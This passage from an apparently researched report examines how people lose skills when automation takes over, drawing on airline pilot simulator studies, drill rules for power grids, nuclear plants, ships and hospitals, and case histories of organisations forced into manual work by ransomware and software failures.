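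The pilots did much worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer. They had to navigate with charts and VOR stations, which are radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had trained on VORs, but none still practised with them. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, 15 reached it, and none strayed from an assigned speed. But four failed to set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading on the way out. Pilots missed 5 of 32 height assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, because four of them never began a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

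The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings for them. The altimeter lagged, then the heading indicator gave a false reading, and finally every airspeed indicator in the cockpit was wrong.

| | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
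| Strayed from height or heading, or set off the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

The pilots easily noticed that something was wrong, but found it much harder to work out what it was and act in time. The figures show that the heading fault was the hardest to diagnose, although *Use It or Lose It*, Werfelman's (2015) summary for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes it as the easiest. In the airspeed fault, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half set off the warning no more than twice, and the others 4 to 13 times.

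A pilot whose airspeed indication fails has to keep control of the aircraft, but first he has to realise which instrument is wrong. The ability to diagnose a failure seems to fade before hand control, so a pilot who practises by following the flight director is mostly exercising the skill that lasts longest. Casner and colleagues thought such practice was probably not enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp.

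### Minds that wander

About every two minutes, the researchers asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds had wandered 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7 per cent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 per cent when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76).

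Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while a computer navigates lose the ability to navigate without it. If so, pilots might preserve part of the skill by supervising attentively, without any hand flying. The researchers doubt that people can do this reliably, though, because it is hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. The correlations are also imprecise, since with 16 pilots a measured value of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. They may also arise because weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

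The experiment has a larger weakness as a test of deskilling, because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd readings. The silent co-pilot also made the test harder than an ordinary flight, where a colleague would probably have caught some of the errors. US pilots must now rehearse flying without reliable airspeed every two years, so they might cope better with that fault.

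### Recent practice and long experience

In his Cranfield University doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) studied what kind of experience protects manual flying skills. He tested 66 pilots from one short-haul airline in a Boeing 737 simulator, just after a two-day proficiency check that none of them had failed. They flew an ILS approach on raw data with one engine shut down, a shifting crosswind, and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Cloud hid the runway at the decision height, so they had to climb away on one engine.

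An examiner judged the hand flying of 22 per cent of the pilots to be tolerable but notably weaker than the airline wanted. A second examiner watched 16 of the flights and nearly always agreed with the first. The pilots' total flying hours did not predict how well they did. Pilots did better if they had made more of the longer hand-flown approaches in the past month, especially at holding a steady airspeed on the ILS (a correlation of −0.44 between recent approaches and variation in speed). Poor speed control contributes to many accidents involving hand flying.

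Ebbatson concluded that recent practice outweighs long-term experience, but his statistics support this less firmly than they appear to. His significance values for recent practice match a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the expected direction, while those for long-term experience match a stricter two-sided test. Under the two-sided test, recent practice is linked to 5 measures of performance instead of 12, and long-term experience to 6. The airspeed result remains significant. Long-term experience was linked only to how smoothly pilots moved the controls, not to how closely the aircraft kept to its path or speed.

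Ebbatson suggested repeating the work with long-haul pilots, who may make only six or eight flights a month and land on just some of them. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared 126 randomly selected airline pilots, grouped by fleet (short-haul or long-haul) and rank (captain or first officer). Each flew an ILS approach by hand on raw data. Long-haul pilots followed the beams less accurately, and fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school.

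This can be consistent with the finding that hand skills hold up, because the two studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a localiser or glide-slope error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged every deviation from the beams. Long-haul pilots may therefore deviate more on average than short-haul pilots and still stay within limits. Hand skills seem to become less precise with disuse and can fail when the flying gets hard, as in the missed approach. The pilots who lost track of their position, by contrast, made outright mistakes in ordinary conditions.

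Neither study of recent practice assigned pilots different amounts of hand flying. Ebbatson points out that how often pilots fly by hand depends partly on their attitude, as well as on route and weather, so better pilots may choose to do more of it. Long-haul pilots also differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, including the aircraft they fly.

### How much practice, and of what kind

Ebbatson's pilots averaged 25 flights and three longer hand-flown approaches in the month before the test. If each pilot landed the aircraft on half of those flights, they flew about a quarter of their own approaches by hand, and a much smaller share of their total flying time. With that much practice, more than a fifth performed weakly. But the number of hand-flown approaches varied from none to ten, and recent practice explained only about 19 per cent of the differences in airspeed control. The results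 support regular practice but don't show how much is enough.

They do cast doubt on whether simulator exercises every two years are enough on their own. A pilot who makes three such approaches a month makes 72 between one round of required exercises and the next. If skill depends on practice in the past few weeks, a pilot who flies by hand only in the simulator will be out of practice for most of those two years. The correlation also suggests that pilots benefit from approaches on which nothing goes wrong, whereas Bauer's model assumes that people learn only from the machine's failures.

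Three approaches a month would do little for the skills that failed in the NASA experiment unless the pilots also turned off the map. Casner and colleagues proposed more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis, in flight or in recurrent training, and noted good evidence that cheaper computer-based simulators can maintain such skills. Practice also has to vary. The seven pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others on any of the three faults. The researchers thought this training might have covered only a few familiar failures.

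All of this assumes that pilots mastered hand flying to begin with. Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result on hand control might not hold if airlines or flight schools cut back the early training.

### Practising with passengers aboard

Pilots told Ebbatson that practising on real flights was a "catch 22". Turning the automation off raises their workload and may let the aircraft stray outside its limits, but leaving it on lets their skills fade. When he asked the 66 pilots about working with automation, 77 per cent thought their own skills had deteriorated. Captain Mohan Ranganathan, an aviation safety consultant and former Boeing instructor, made the same point in The New Indian Express' *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* (2026). These are opinions, though the simulator studies give them some support.

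Ebbatson's thesis opens with the crew of an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands Airport, who chose to practise landing by hand in fairly good weather. They switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust but kept the flight director on. They had not selected its approach mode, so it gave no prompt to descend, and the aircraft flew through the glide slope and ended up slightly high. The crew then switched off the flight director too and continued on raw data. The aircraft oscillated around the beams and lost too much speed, so the pilot had to raise the nose sharply over the runway, and the tail hit the ground. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

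The accident is evidence for both sides, because it shows that hand flying can cause the damage it is meant to prevent, but a pilot in better practice would probably have recovered from a small error in height. It also shows a weakness in leaving everything to the captain's judgement, since the weather was good and the decision to fly by hand looked sensible. The trouble started with a wrong setting, and the crew responded by turning off more automation in the middle of the approach. Some pilots in the NASA simulator also drifted off the beams, but they noticed quickly and climbed away for another attempt. An airline could require pilots to climb away in this situation during practice, so that a pilot already in difficulty does not carry on to the runway.

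Ebbatson also mentions an Airbus A330 whose flight-control computers malfunctioned in 2008 and pitched the aircraft nose-down in cruise. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered, and the investigators praised their manual handling. Even when such an aircraft is flown by hand, the pilot's inputs pass through computers whose work no pilot could do. One accident and one rescue are too little evidence to tell whether practice on ordinary flights saves more people than it endangers. Ebbatson left that judgment to regulators and airlines, and the FAA's committee recommended that every airline carry out a formal risk assessment of such practice.

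Some airlines discourage hand flying instead. The FAA warns that policies requiring too much automation may weaken pilots' ability to fly without it. Some restrictions are necessary because certain airspace procedures require an autopilot's precision. But a policy that allows hand flying without requiring it may change little. In the NASA study, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which is the easiest form of practice. Without a quota, the pilots who most need to practise on raw data, without the flight director, can avoid it. A quota might lead crews to practise in poor conditions, and they might ignore it, as most ships seem to have ignored the Navy's daily star-sight rule.

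### The limits of simulators

A simulator lets pilots practise failures that no airline would create on a real flight, and mistakes there do no harm. Its weakness lies partly in how airlines use it. The FAA notes that many hand-flown exercises are "well-known and repetitive" and may not reveal a pilot's skill outside them. In Ebbatson's study, the weakest fifth of pilots had passed their check within the previous two days.

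The FAA also wants exercises to run longer. An airline that tests a pilot only from the start of the final approach, with the aircraft already set up to land, mostly tests hand control. If the exercise starts in the descent, the pilot also has to plan the approach, manage speed, talk to controllers and cope with changes. For a runaway trim, in which the trim system keeps pushing the aircraft's nose up or down, the FAA recommends continuing after the pilots have steadied the aircraft, until they have diagnosed the fault, run the checklists and landed. One surprise it suggests is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from controllers.

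Ebbatson thought his simulator reproduced sideways swings poorly, which may explain why examiners paid little attention to rudder work on the approach. Several airlines shared the simulator, so he could test pilots only when it was free for an extra half-hour.

Regulators disagree about how to train pilots for unforeseen failures. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 went into an uncontrolled descent because of a problem in a flight-control computer, and Airbus said solar radiation might have caused the problem. According to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study 'competency-based' pilot training methods*, about three-quarters of national regulators now allow some training that grades pilots on nine general competencies instead of a list of set tasks. The nine include manual control of the flight path, problem solving and workload management. Supporters expect pilots who manage a simulated electrical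 fault well to bring the same habits to a fault they have never seen.

At the 2025 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, the United States objected that there were "no comparative trials against conventional training". The FAA plans to begin its own review in 2026. The NASA results give some reason to doubt the value of rehearsing failures, but they do not show that general competencies transfer any better. A trial could train one group of pilots each way and then give both groups the same unfamiliar fault.

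Automation is spreading to the parts of a flight that pilots still fly by hand. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the European regulator is working on requirements for AI in aviation, including the cockpit. In October 2026 the FAA proposed conditions for approving an automated take-off system on the Embraer E195-E2. The system is billed as the first on a commercial passenger jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). Take-off is one of the two moments when almost every pilot still has to fly by hand. An airline that automated it on every departure would have to decide how often its crews should switch the system off and do it themselves.

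## What do drills and skill reserves keep ready?

Organisations rely on drills when they can't practise a skill during ordinary work, as airline pilots can over thousands of flights. An electricity company can't black out a city every month to practise restoring power, and a hospital can't shut down its electronic records whenever nurses need to practise using paper ones. Some of these organisations can also call on a reserve of trained people.

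### How a degraded-mode drill works

Control room operators read instruments and operate switches across a power grid through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2017) studied how eight power companies would restart their networks after a blackout if SCADA had also failed.

Dispatchers would send crews to substations to read meters, work the switches by hand and report back. In the control room, staff would mark up paper diagrams of the network. Most of the companies would also use a spreadsheet to track the load and spare generation on each island, a section of grid that runs on its own until operators can join it to the others. This helps dispatchers avoid reconnecting more customers than the generators can supply. Substation meters generally show amperes and control rooms work in megawatts, so operators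 need conversion tables.

A drill rehearses all this against a standard, which for a grid restart means keeping voltage and frequency within set limits. FERC suggested that trainers run their simulator without its remote control and monitoring functions, while support staff enter each manual step to check whether the simulated grid would have stayed stable. Observers then write down what went wrong, and the company fixes it before the next drill.

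The few companies that had drilled this way by 2016 found that field crews needed security escorts and that people drafted into unfamiliar jobs needed training. They also improved their meter-reading forms by using them in the drills. Another company focused its drills on who gives local crews their orders. Its crews usually answer to the distribution control centre after a storm, but to the transmission operators during a restart.

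All eight companies told FERC that they could restore power without SCADA, though more slowly. Most had never practiced losing SCADA in a restoration exercise, so they were relying on plans and on experience of other emergencies. FERC had picked volunteers it regarded as competent, so the rest of the industry was probably no better prepared.

### Four regimes compared

The table compares the grid rules with those for nuclear operators, ships' crews and hospitals. A blackstart unit is a power station that can start without electricity from the grid.

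| | Grid restart | Nuclear operators | Emergency steering | Hospital downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | NERC reliability standards, binding under US federal law | US regulation 10 CFR 55.59 | SOLAS, the international treaty on safety at sea, chapter V, regulation 26 | US hospital rules on emergencies in general |
| Interval | System operators train yearly; field and blackstart crews train for two hours every two calendar years; each unit has a test every three | Written exam in each programme of up to 24 months; operating test yearly | Every three months | Two exercises a year, on any kind of emergency |
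| Who takes part | Control rooms, field switching staff, power stations | Every licensed operator | Crew on the bridge and in the steering-gear compartment | Whoever the hospital chooses |
| How success is judged | Units must start unaided; staff need training records | Each person passes or fails | The crew records the date and details | The hospital reviews its own response |

The grid rules are in *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, cited here in its British Columbia edition. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and FERC approves them for the United States. The requirements are stricter for machines than for people. A generating unit must show that it can start while cut off from the grid and energise a bus, the heavy conductor that feeds power out to the lines, and its owner must record how long that took. Crew members need two hours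 of training every two calendar years, with no pass mark, so someone who trained in January 2024 could wait until December 2026 to train again. Under NERC's companion standard, the coordinators who oversee whole regions must run two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year.

Nuclear operators are the only group in the table who must each prove that they can still do the job. Section 55.59, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires every licence holder to pass the written exam and the annual operating test, and the renewal rule in the eCFR makes passing them a condition of keeping the licence. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also aim to watch control-room work and requalification training every quarter, though they may defer a visit. Section 55.53 requires operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence.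 Anyone who falls short must work 40 supervised hours on shift before returning. The newer Part 53 of the eCFR keeps the 24-month limit but has each plant propose its own examination programme.

SOLAS sets the shortest interval between drills. The text published by the Danish Maritime Authority requires the emergency steering drill to include direct control of the rudder from the steering-gear compartment, communication with the bridge and, where the ship has them, alternative power supplies. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610* tells British ships to record the details in the official logbook. Neither text sets a time limit for regaining control or asks for different people to take a turn. Crews must also test the steering gear within 12 hours before departure. The Nautical Institute's *Check your steering gear*, a mariner's report, describes a failure on departure in which disaster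 was avoided only because tugs were still attached.

Hospitals have the loosest rules on preparing for computer failures. Under 42 CFR 482.15, a US hospital must test its emergency plan twice a year, and one of the two exercises may be a tabletop discussion. A hospital could meet this requirement by rehearsing a flood and a mass shooting every year, without ever practising charting on paper. The SAFER guides, which are voluntary federal guidance on electronic health records, recommend unannounced downtime drills.

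### Do drills help when it counts?

The best evidence comes from maternity wards, where staff drill for rare emergencies and hospitals record how every baby fares. *Does training in obstetric emergencies improve neonatal outcome?* (Draycott et al., 2006) followed a Bristol hospital that required all its maternity staff to attend an annual day of emergency drills. The rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000, and the rate of brain injuries from lack of oxygen fell from 27 to 14. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand et al., 2020), a randomised trial of a related course across 12 Scottish maternity units, found no clear benefit. The course may have worked less well when trainers took it to other hospitals, or other changes in care may explain some or all of Bristol's improvement.

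For the grid, the evidence is mostly what companies report about themselves. In FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), companies that tested more than the rules required said they had learned things they would otherwise have missed. One had begun running two or three extra blackstart tests a year and including new recruits in them. The study also found a blackstart unit that could not start without power from a utility, and another that could not start on its reserve oil without first burning natural gas.

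Those faults matter because blackstart units also failed when Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021. According to *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*, a news report that cites the official inquiry, 82 per cent of the state's 28 blackstart units broke down, lost output or failed to start at some point in the storm. Fuel shortages affected 39 per cent and freezing equipment 18 per cent. Texas did not need a full restart that week. If it had, a good record in mild-weather tests would have been little help, since such tests don't check the gas supply in a freeze or the equipment in the cold. FERC wanted tests in real cold, with every outside source of electricity removed.

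Drills can become routine for the people in them too. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure. The pilots responded promptly and consistently when each event came as it does in training. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and more varied, and some were wrong. A drill held on an announced date with a familiar fault therefore tests whether people remember the exercise. Organisations may be able to train people for surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training pilots for unexpected events*, found that pilots who had practised on varied and unpredictable faults did better on a new one, though the groups were small.

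Hospitals often have no procedure for records outages, or have one that staff don't follow. Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, examined 76 patient-safety reports related to such outages. In 46 per cent of them, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or the hospital had none. Staff seldom file a report when all goes well, so the share across all outages is probably lower. But a nurse who has never handled the paper forms is unlikely to follow the procedure.

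Realistic drills can be disruptive or dangerous, which is one reason drills tend to become easier. FERC accepts that fuller blackstart tests may be unwise where they would mean cutting off residential customers. A hospital that switches off its records without warning may harm a patient. Drills can be made more realistic with less risk or disruption, for example by drilling the night shift or naming the fault only when the drill starts. During the pandemic the Texas grid operator let companies join its annual simulation remotely, and some found this closer to a real blackout, when they would also be talking from separate control rooms. Others preferred to meet the people they would have to work with.

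### One hour and four weeks

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, advised them in 2023 to prepare to work without critical systems for four weeks or longer after a cyberattack. A one-hour drill can show that staff know where the forms are and can order a blood test on paper, but some of the worst problems appear only later in an outage.

Staffing is one of the things drills and skill reserves keep ready. A post that someone must fill around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for illness or leave. If a job needs ten people at a time, a successful drill with the ten most experienced shows that the organisation can cover one shift. Covering every shift for a month takes at least 42 people, and those on the other shifts may never have taken part in a drill.

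Supplies and equipment also run down. FERC found that restarting a grid without SCADA would take longer than usual, and it recommended backup power at key substations that outlasts the usual batteries, as well as food, shelter and transport for the crews. Paper diagrams and spreadsheets are adequate early in a restart, but as operators join islands together and reconnect to neighbouring grids, they depend more on software that works out whether the network could survive the loss of another line or generator. One company planned to build an offline model and update it every few hours with readings from the field. A drill that ends once the first island has power doesn't practise this later work.

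An organisation can rehearse the later days of a long outage by starting the drill partway through the imagined outage. The scenario might open on day ten, with half the paper forms gone, batteries flat and a shift in charge that has not drilled before. Staff would have to hand over patients on paper, order supplies and decide which postponed work has become urgent. The drill would not reproduce ten days of fatigue.

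### People held in reserve

When an outage lasts longer than its regular staff can cover, an organisation needs more people. Armed forces have the most developed system for this, their reserves. US law requires most members of the Ready Reserve who belong to units to attend at least 48 drills and train on active duty for at least 14 days each year. Units usually hold four drills in a weekend, so reservists drill about one weekend a month. Reservists have a legal duty to report when called up, officers who already know them, and equipment waiting for them.

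The Individual Ready Reserve consists mainly of former soldiers with service obligations left to run, who usually don't train. In 1991 the Army called up about 20,000 of them for the Gulf War. *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up: Skill Decay* (Wisher et al., 1991) found that their job knowledge had mostly faded within six months of leaving the service, while their shooting held up until about ten months, as facts and procedures are generally forgotten before physical skills. In the Iraq war, availability was the problem. The New York Times reported in November 2004, in *Former G.I.'s, Ordered to War, Fight Not to Go*, that of about 4,000 of these soldiers ordered up, more than 1,800 had asked for an exemption or a delay.

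In 2020 Britain quickly restored former clinicians to its registers, but far fewer returned to work than came forward. Under emergency legislation, the General Medical Council gave temporary registration in late March to about 11,800 doctors who had left practice within the previous three years, and soon added some who had been out for up to six. British newspapers reported in January 2021, citing NHS England figures, that about 40,000 former doctors and nurses had applied to return, some 30,000 were eligible and about 5,000 had jobs by July 2020. Part of the gap arose because hospitals in many areas needed less help than they had feared, and part because the virus endangered older staff, many of whom could work only by telephone.

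But administration also got in the way. Retired doctors who wanted to give vaccinations that winter had to submit as many as 21 documents, including proof of training in fire safety and in preventing radicalisation, until the government dropped several of the requirements. The United States had a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when hospitals could not check volunteers' credentials, and responded by funding state registers that verify licences in advance. Verifying licences is inexpensive when done beforehand but very slow during a crisis.

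The earlier hospital network example shows how large such a register might need to be. After staff cuts, the network had 34 readers on duty, who could cover 1,360 of its 2,000 urgent scans a day, leaving 640 unread. If retired radiologists had kept 60 per cent of their skill, each could read 30 scans a day, and the network would need 22 of them every day, or 31 people working five days a week. If only one name in eight became a working reader, as in England, the register would need about 250 names. Better preparation should improve that ratio, but a register with 31 names would almost certainly be too small.

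Amateur radio operators keep up their skill for pleasure. The US Federal Communications Commission licenses them after a written exam, and its rules list emergency communication among the purposes of the service. A licence lasts ten years and can be renewed without another test, so it is weak evidence of current skill. Amateurs stay able because many of them go on the air every week with their own equipment. Each June thousands also spend a weekend operating from fields and car parks, often on generators or batteries. The rules limit drills for amateurs registered with civil defence organisations to one hour a week, but allow exercises of up to 72 hours twice a year.

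After Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's communications in 2017, the American Red Cross asked the national amateur radio association for up to 50 operators, and 22 went. They passed on messages and helped record survivors so that relatives could find them. Such volunteers already know how to run a radio, but they still have to learn the relief agency's forms, chain of command and message system, so emergency groups ask members to take courses in incident management.

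People in a reserve can keep their skills but lose track of how the system they return to works. A radiologist who retired five years ago may read a scan unaided better than a colleague who has always had AI, but not know how to log in, where images now arrive or whom to call about a bleed. She needs a few days a year in the department to keep up with these changes. Those days would also let the hospital test her reading and find out whether she would come when called.

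### Which kind of practice suits which skill

Drills suit short procedures with a fixed order, which people forget quickly and can relearn in an afternoon. Examples are taking control of a rudder from the steering-gear compartment, switching a ward to paper and starting a blackstart unit. Many failures in switching to manual work come from equipment, telephone lists or an unclear chain of command, and a drill exposes these problems even if nobody's skill improves. Quarterly practice seems reasonable for crews who must act within minutes. The grid's two hours every two years seems too little for anyone whose part in a restart is unlike their normal job.

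A reserve suits work that needs many people and can wait days for them, such as copying orders, relaying messages or reading a backlog of routine scans. It works best when members also use the skill elsewhere, as a reservist who drives lorries for a living does. It is poorly suited to work that must be done within hours.

Skills that depend on continual adjustment or on searching for something unexpected need regular live use. Examples include reading urgent scans and diagnosing an instrument that is behaving oddly, and evidence from airline pilots suggests that holding a precise speed by hand is another. SOLAS treats ordinary steering as a skill of this kind. Besides the quarterly drill, regulation 24 requires crews to test manual steering after long use of the autopilot and to have a qualified helmsman ready to take over in crowded or dangerous waters.

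Reserves also depend on daily use, because people have to acquire a skill before they can retire with it. The General Medical Council could call on doctors who had been treating patients three years earlier. If a hospital hands all its scan reading to AI, the people who retire 20 years later will not be able to read scans without it. Its reserve would then run out of skilled people, as happened to the Navigation Foundation, which closed when its celestial navigators died.

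## What happened when organisations were forced back to manual work?

Ransomware locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, on 19 March 2019. The attack began with an infected email and spread to thousands of servers and PCs, according to Microsoft (2019), which helped with the recovery. BTW Media, relaying Microsoft's account, says that some plants ran by hand and that former employees who knew the older processes came back to help.

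Hydro published production figures as it recovered, so its case gives a better measure of manual output than most. Its largest business, Extruded Solutions, presses aluminium into made-to-order shapes. Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019) put it at about half capacity two days after the attack, with some deliveries coming from stock. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) gave 70 to 80 per cent after a week, and Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019) reported about 85 per cent after five weeks. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* reported the other four business areas at normal capacity by the eighth day, two of them with more manual work than usual. The worst-hit unit, Building Systems, part of Extruded Solutions, was almost at a standstill for a week and then restarted at about 20 per cent.

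These differences suggest that access to customer orders broke down first. A smelter can go on making much the same metal for days without hearing from a customer, and Hydro had kept its factories separate from its office IT, which helped it sustain production (Havtil's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, from the Norwegian regulator). Extruded Solutions has more than 30,000 customers who want different shapes. Its workers could still run the presses, but they did not know which shapes to make or who had ordered them.

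Much of Hydro's recovery from the cyber-attack consisted of finding out what customers had ordered. The company's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes how several sites coped. In Belgium, a sales manager had happened to print the whole order book hours before anyone noticed the attack, and the plant built a manual system around it. In Hamburg, an emergency plan included a printed list of 16,000 spare parts. British staff took orders by fax and drew plans with pencil and ruler. A Danish team bought a server and 25 PCs and quickly programmed a new shop-floor system. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes a plant that set up old computers from storage to print order forms and had idle salespeople carry the forms to the workers.

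So part of the "manual" output depended on replacement computers, and the figures leave out the extra labour. The company has an interest in reassuring customers, but it admitted that paperwork lagged behind production. On 5 April, most operations were at or near normal output, but reporting, billing and invoicing were still delayed (Claims Journal, 2019).

### Four months of recovery in Ireland

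Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs public health services, had a longer outage and less to fall back on. An employee opened a malicious spreadsheet in March 2021, and on 14 May the attackers set off ransomware that encrypted what managers estimated was about 80 per cent of the HSE's systems. The HSE shut down the rest to contain the damage. Most of what follows comes from PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board. It was based on documents and on interviews at a sample of hospitals and community services.

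Staff went back to pen and paper. They communicated by mobile phone, analogue phone and fax, sent runners with laboratory samples and results, and tracked beds on whiteboards. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services. Recovery would probably have taken much longer if the attackers had not released a decryption key after six days. Even with the key, only about half of the applications were working again after a month, and it took until 21 September to restore 99 per cent of them. That was 130 days after the attack, compared with an average of 70 days cited in the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

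Email and networked phones failed at once. Some continuity plans existed only as computer files, so staff could not open them, and some hospitals had no call trees (lists of who phones whom). Some employees learned of the attack from the news. The response teams spent their first days drawing up contact lists and deciding which systems to restore first. The HSE did not formally make patient care the top priority of its recovery strategy until the eleventh day. Its emergency plans covered storms, epidemics and serious accidents, but all assumed that computers would be working.

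PwC found that services still using paper patient records were best able to carry on. Community staff who were used to paper charts adapted quickly, while some staff elsewhere had never worked with paper and risked overlooking information in an unfamiliar layout. PwC considers the reliance on paper lucky in this case, but also a sign of how much the service needs to modernise. Modernising would replace the paper records used by the services that coped best.

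Interviewees told PwC that health workers were good in emergencies because they were always in one. PwC's review suggests that this talent for improvising had made preparation seem less necessary. Improvising also had risks. One surgeon asked where a patient due for surgery was, when the patient had already had the operation.

Ascension, one of the largest hospital chains in the United States, lost access to its electronic records in a ransomware attack on 8 May 2024 and restored them across its hospitals by mid-June. It said its staff were trained for such disruptions. But KFF Health News reported in June that an intensive-care nurse in Wichita, Kansas, had nearly given a critically ill patient the wrong drug when she could no longer check it by scanning a barcode. Before barcodes, nurses used other checks to give drugs safely, such as having a second nurse read the label. A hospital that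 has dropped those checks because software does the job has to restore them, along with paper charts, when the software fails.

### Work with no manual mode

Some services stopped altogether, including radiotherapy, which ended at all five of the HSE's centres on the day of the attack. A modern radiotherapy machine receives each patient's plan over the network and moves dozens of thin metal plates to shape the beam. Nobody can calculate those positions on paper or set them by hand, and a dose given to the wrong place can do serious harm. The only fallback was another machine, so the HSE arranged for private hospitals to treat some of the most urgent patients.

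Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, shut down its own systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and built no cars for about five weeks. It normally builds around 1,000 a day in Britain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. JLR's workers still knew how to assemble cars, but a car plant depends on thousands of parts arriving in the order that particular cars come down the line, and software tracks that order. Hydro could run a press from a printed order form, whereas JLR apparently had nothing comparable for an assembly line.

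Delta Air Lines is a less obvious case because it had the people and the aircraft. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Most airlines recovered within a day or two. Delta, which runs up to 5,000 flights a day, cancelled about 7,000 over five days, more than a quarter of its schedule. Delta said its crews were ready to work, but the software that matches them to flights could not keep up with the changes. Assigning a pilot depends on where she is, which aircraft she may fly and how many hours she has worked, and each change affects later flights. A skilled scheduler can solve this for a few crews. In terms of the fallback capacity ratio, each scheduler could handle too few assignments a day for the number needed, and practice could not have closed the gap.

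In September 2025 ransomware disabled check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplies to many airlines, so they all lost it at once. Staff at Brussels Airport wrote boarding passes by hand and used laptops, but queues grew, and the airport asked airlines to cancel about 140 of the 276 departures scheduled for the following Monday.

The table lists these cases alongside the Mississippi hospital attack of February 2026. The outputs are not strictly comparable, because a postponed clinic appointment and an unbuilt car are different kinds of loss.

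| Case and cause | What staff fell back on | Output during the outage | Duration | What broke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydro's Extruded Solutions, 2019 (ransomware) | Printed orders, fax, phones, replacement PCs | 50% after two days, 70–80% after a week, 85% after five weeks | More than five weeks | Information about orders |
| Irish health service, 2021 (ransomware) | Paper, phones, runners, whiteboards | Cancellations at 31 of 54 acute hospitals; no radiotherapy at five centres | 130 days to restore 99% of applications | Email, phones and contact lists |
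| Ascension, 2024 (ransomware) | Paper charts and orders | Some ambulances diverted, some care postponed | About five weeks | Electronic records and automatic drug checks |
| Delta, 2024 (faulty update) | Schedulers working by hand | Roughly 70% of flights | Five days | Matching crews to flights |
| Brussels Airport, 2025 (ransomware at a supplier) | Handwritten boarding passes, laptops | About half of one day's departures | Several days | Speed of check-in |
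| JLR, 2025 (cyberattack) | Nothing for car production | None | Five weeks, then a gradual restart | Production systems |
| University of Mississippi Medical Center, 2026 (ransomware) | Paper charts | Hospitals open, clinics closed | Nine days | Supply of paper forms |

### What the outages cost patients

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) measured the harm from ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used claims data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to compare attacked hospitals with others before and after each attack. Attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 per cent fewer patients in the first week, and numbers recovered within about three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100. These patients had been admitted before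 the attack, so the rise cannot come from hospitals diverting less seriously ill people.

The three researchers estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years. The estimate excludes younger patients, those who died elsewhere and those whose care came too late. Individual deaths are hard to attribute to an attack, but in 2025 King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during a 2024 attack on its blood-testing supplier, and that a long wait for a test result was one of the contributing factors.

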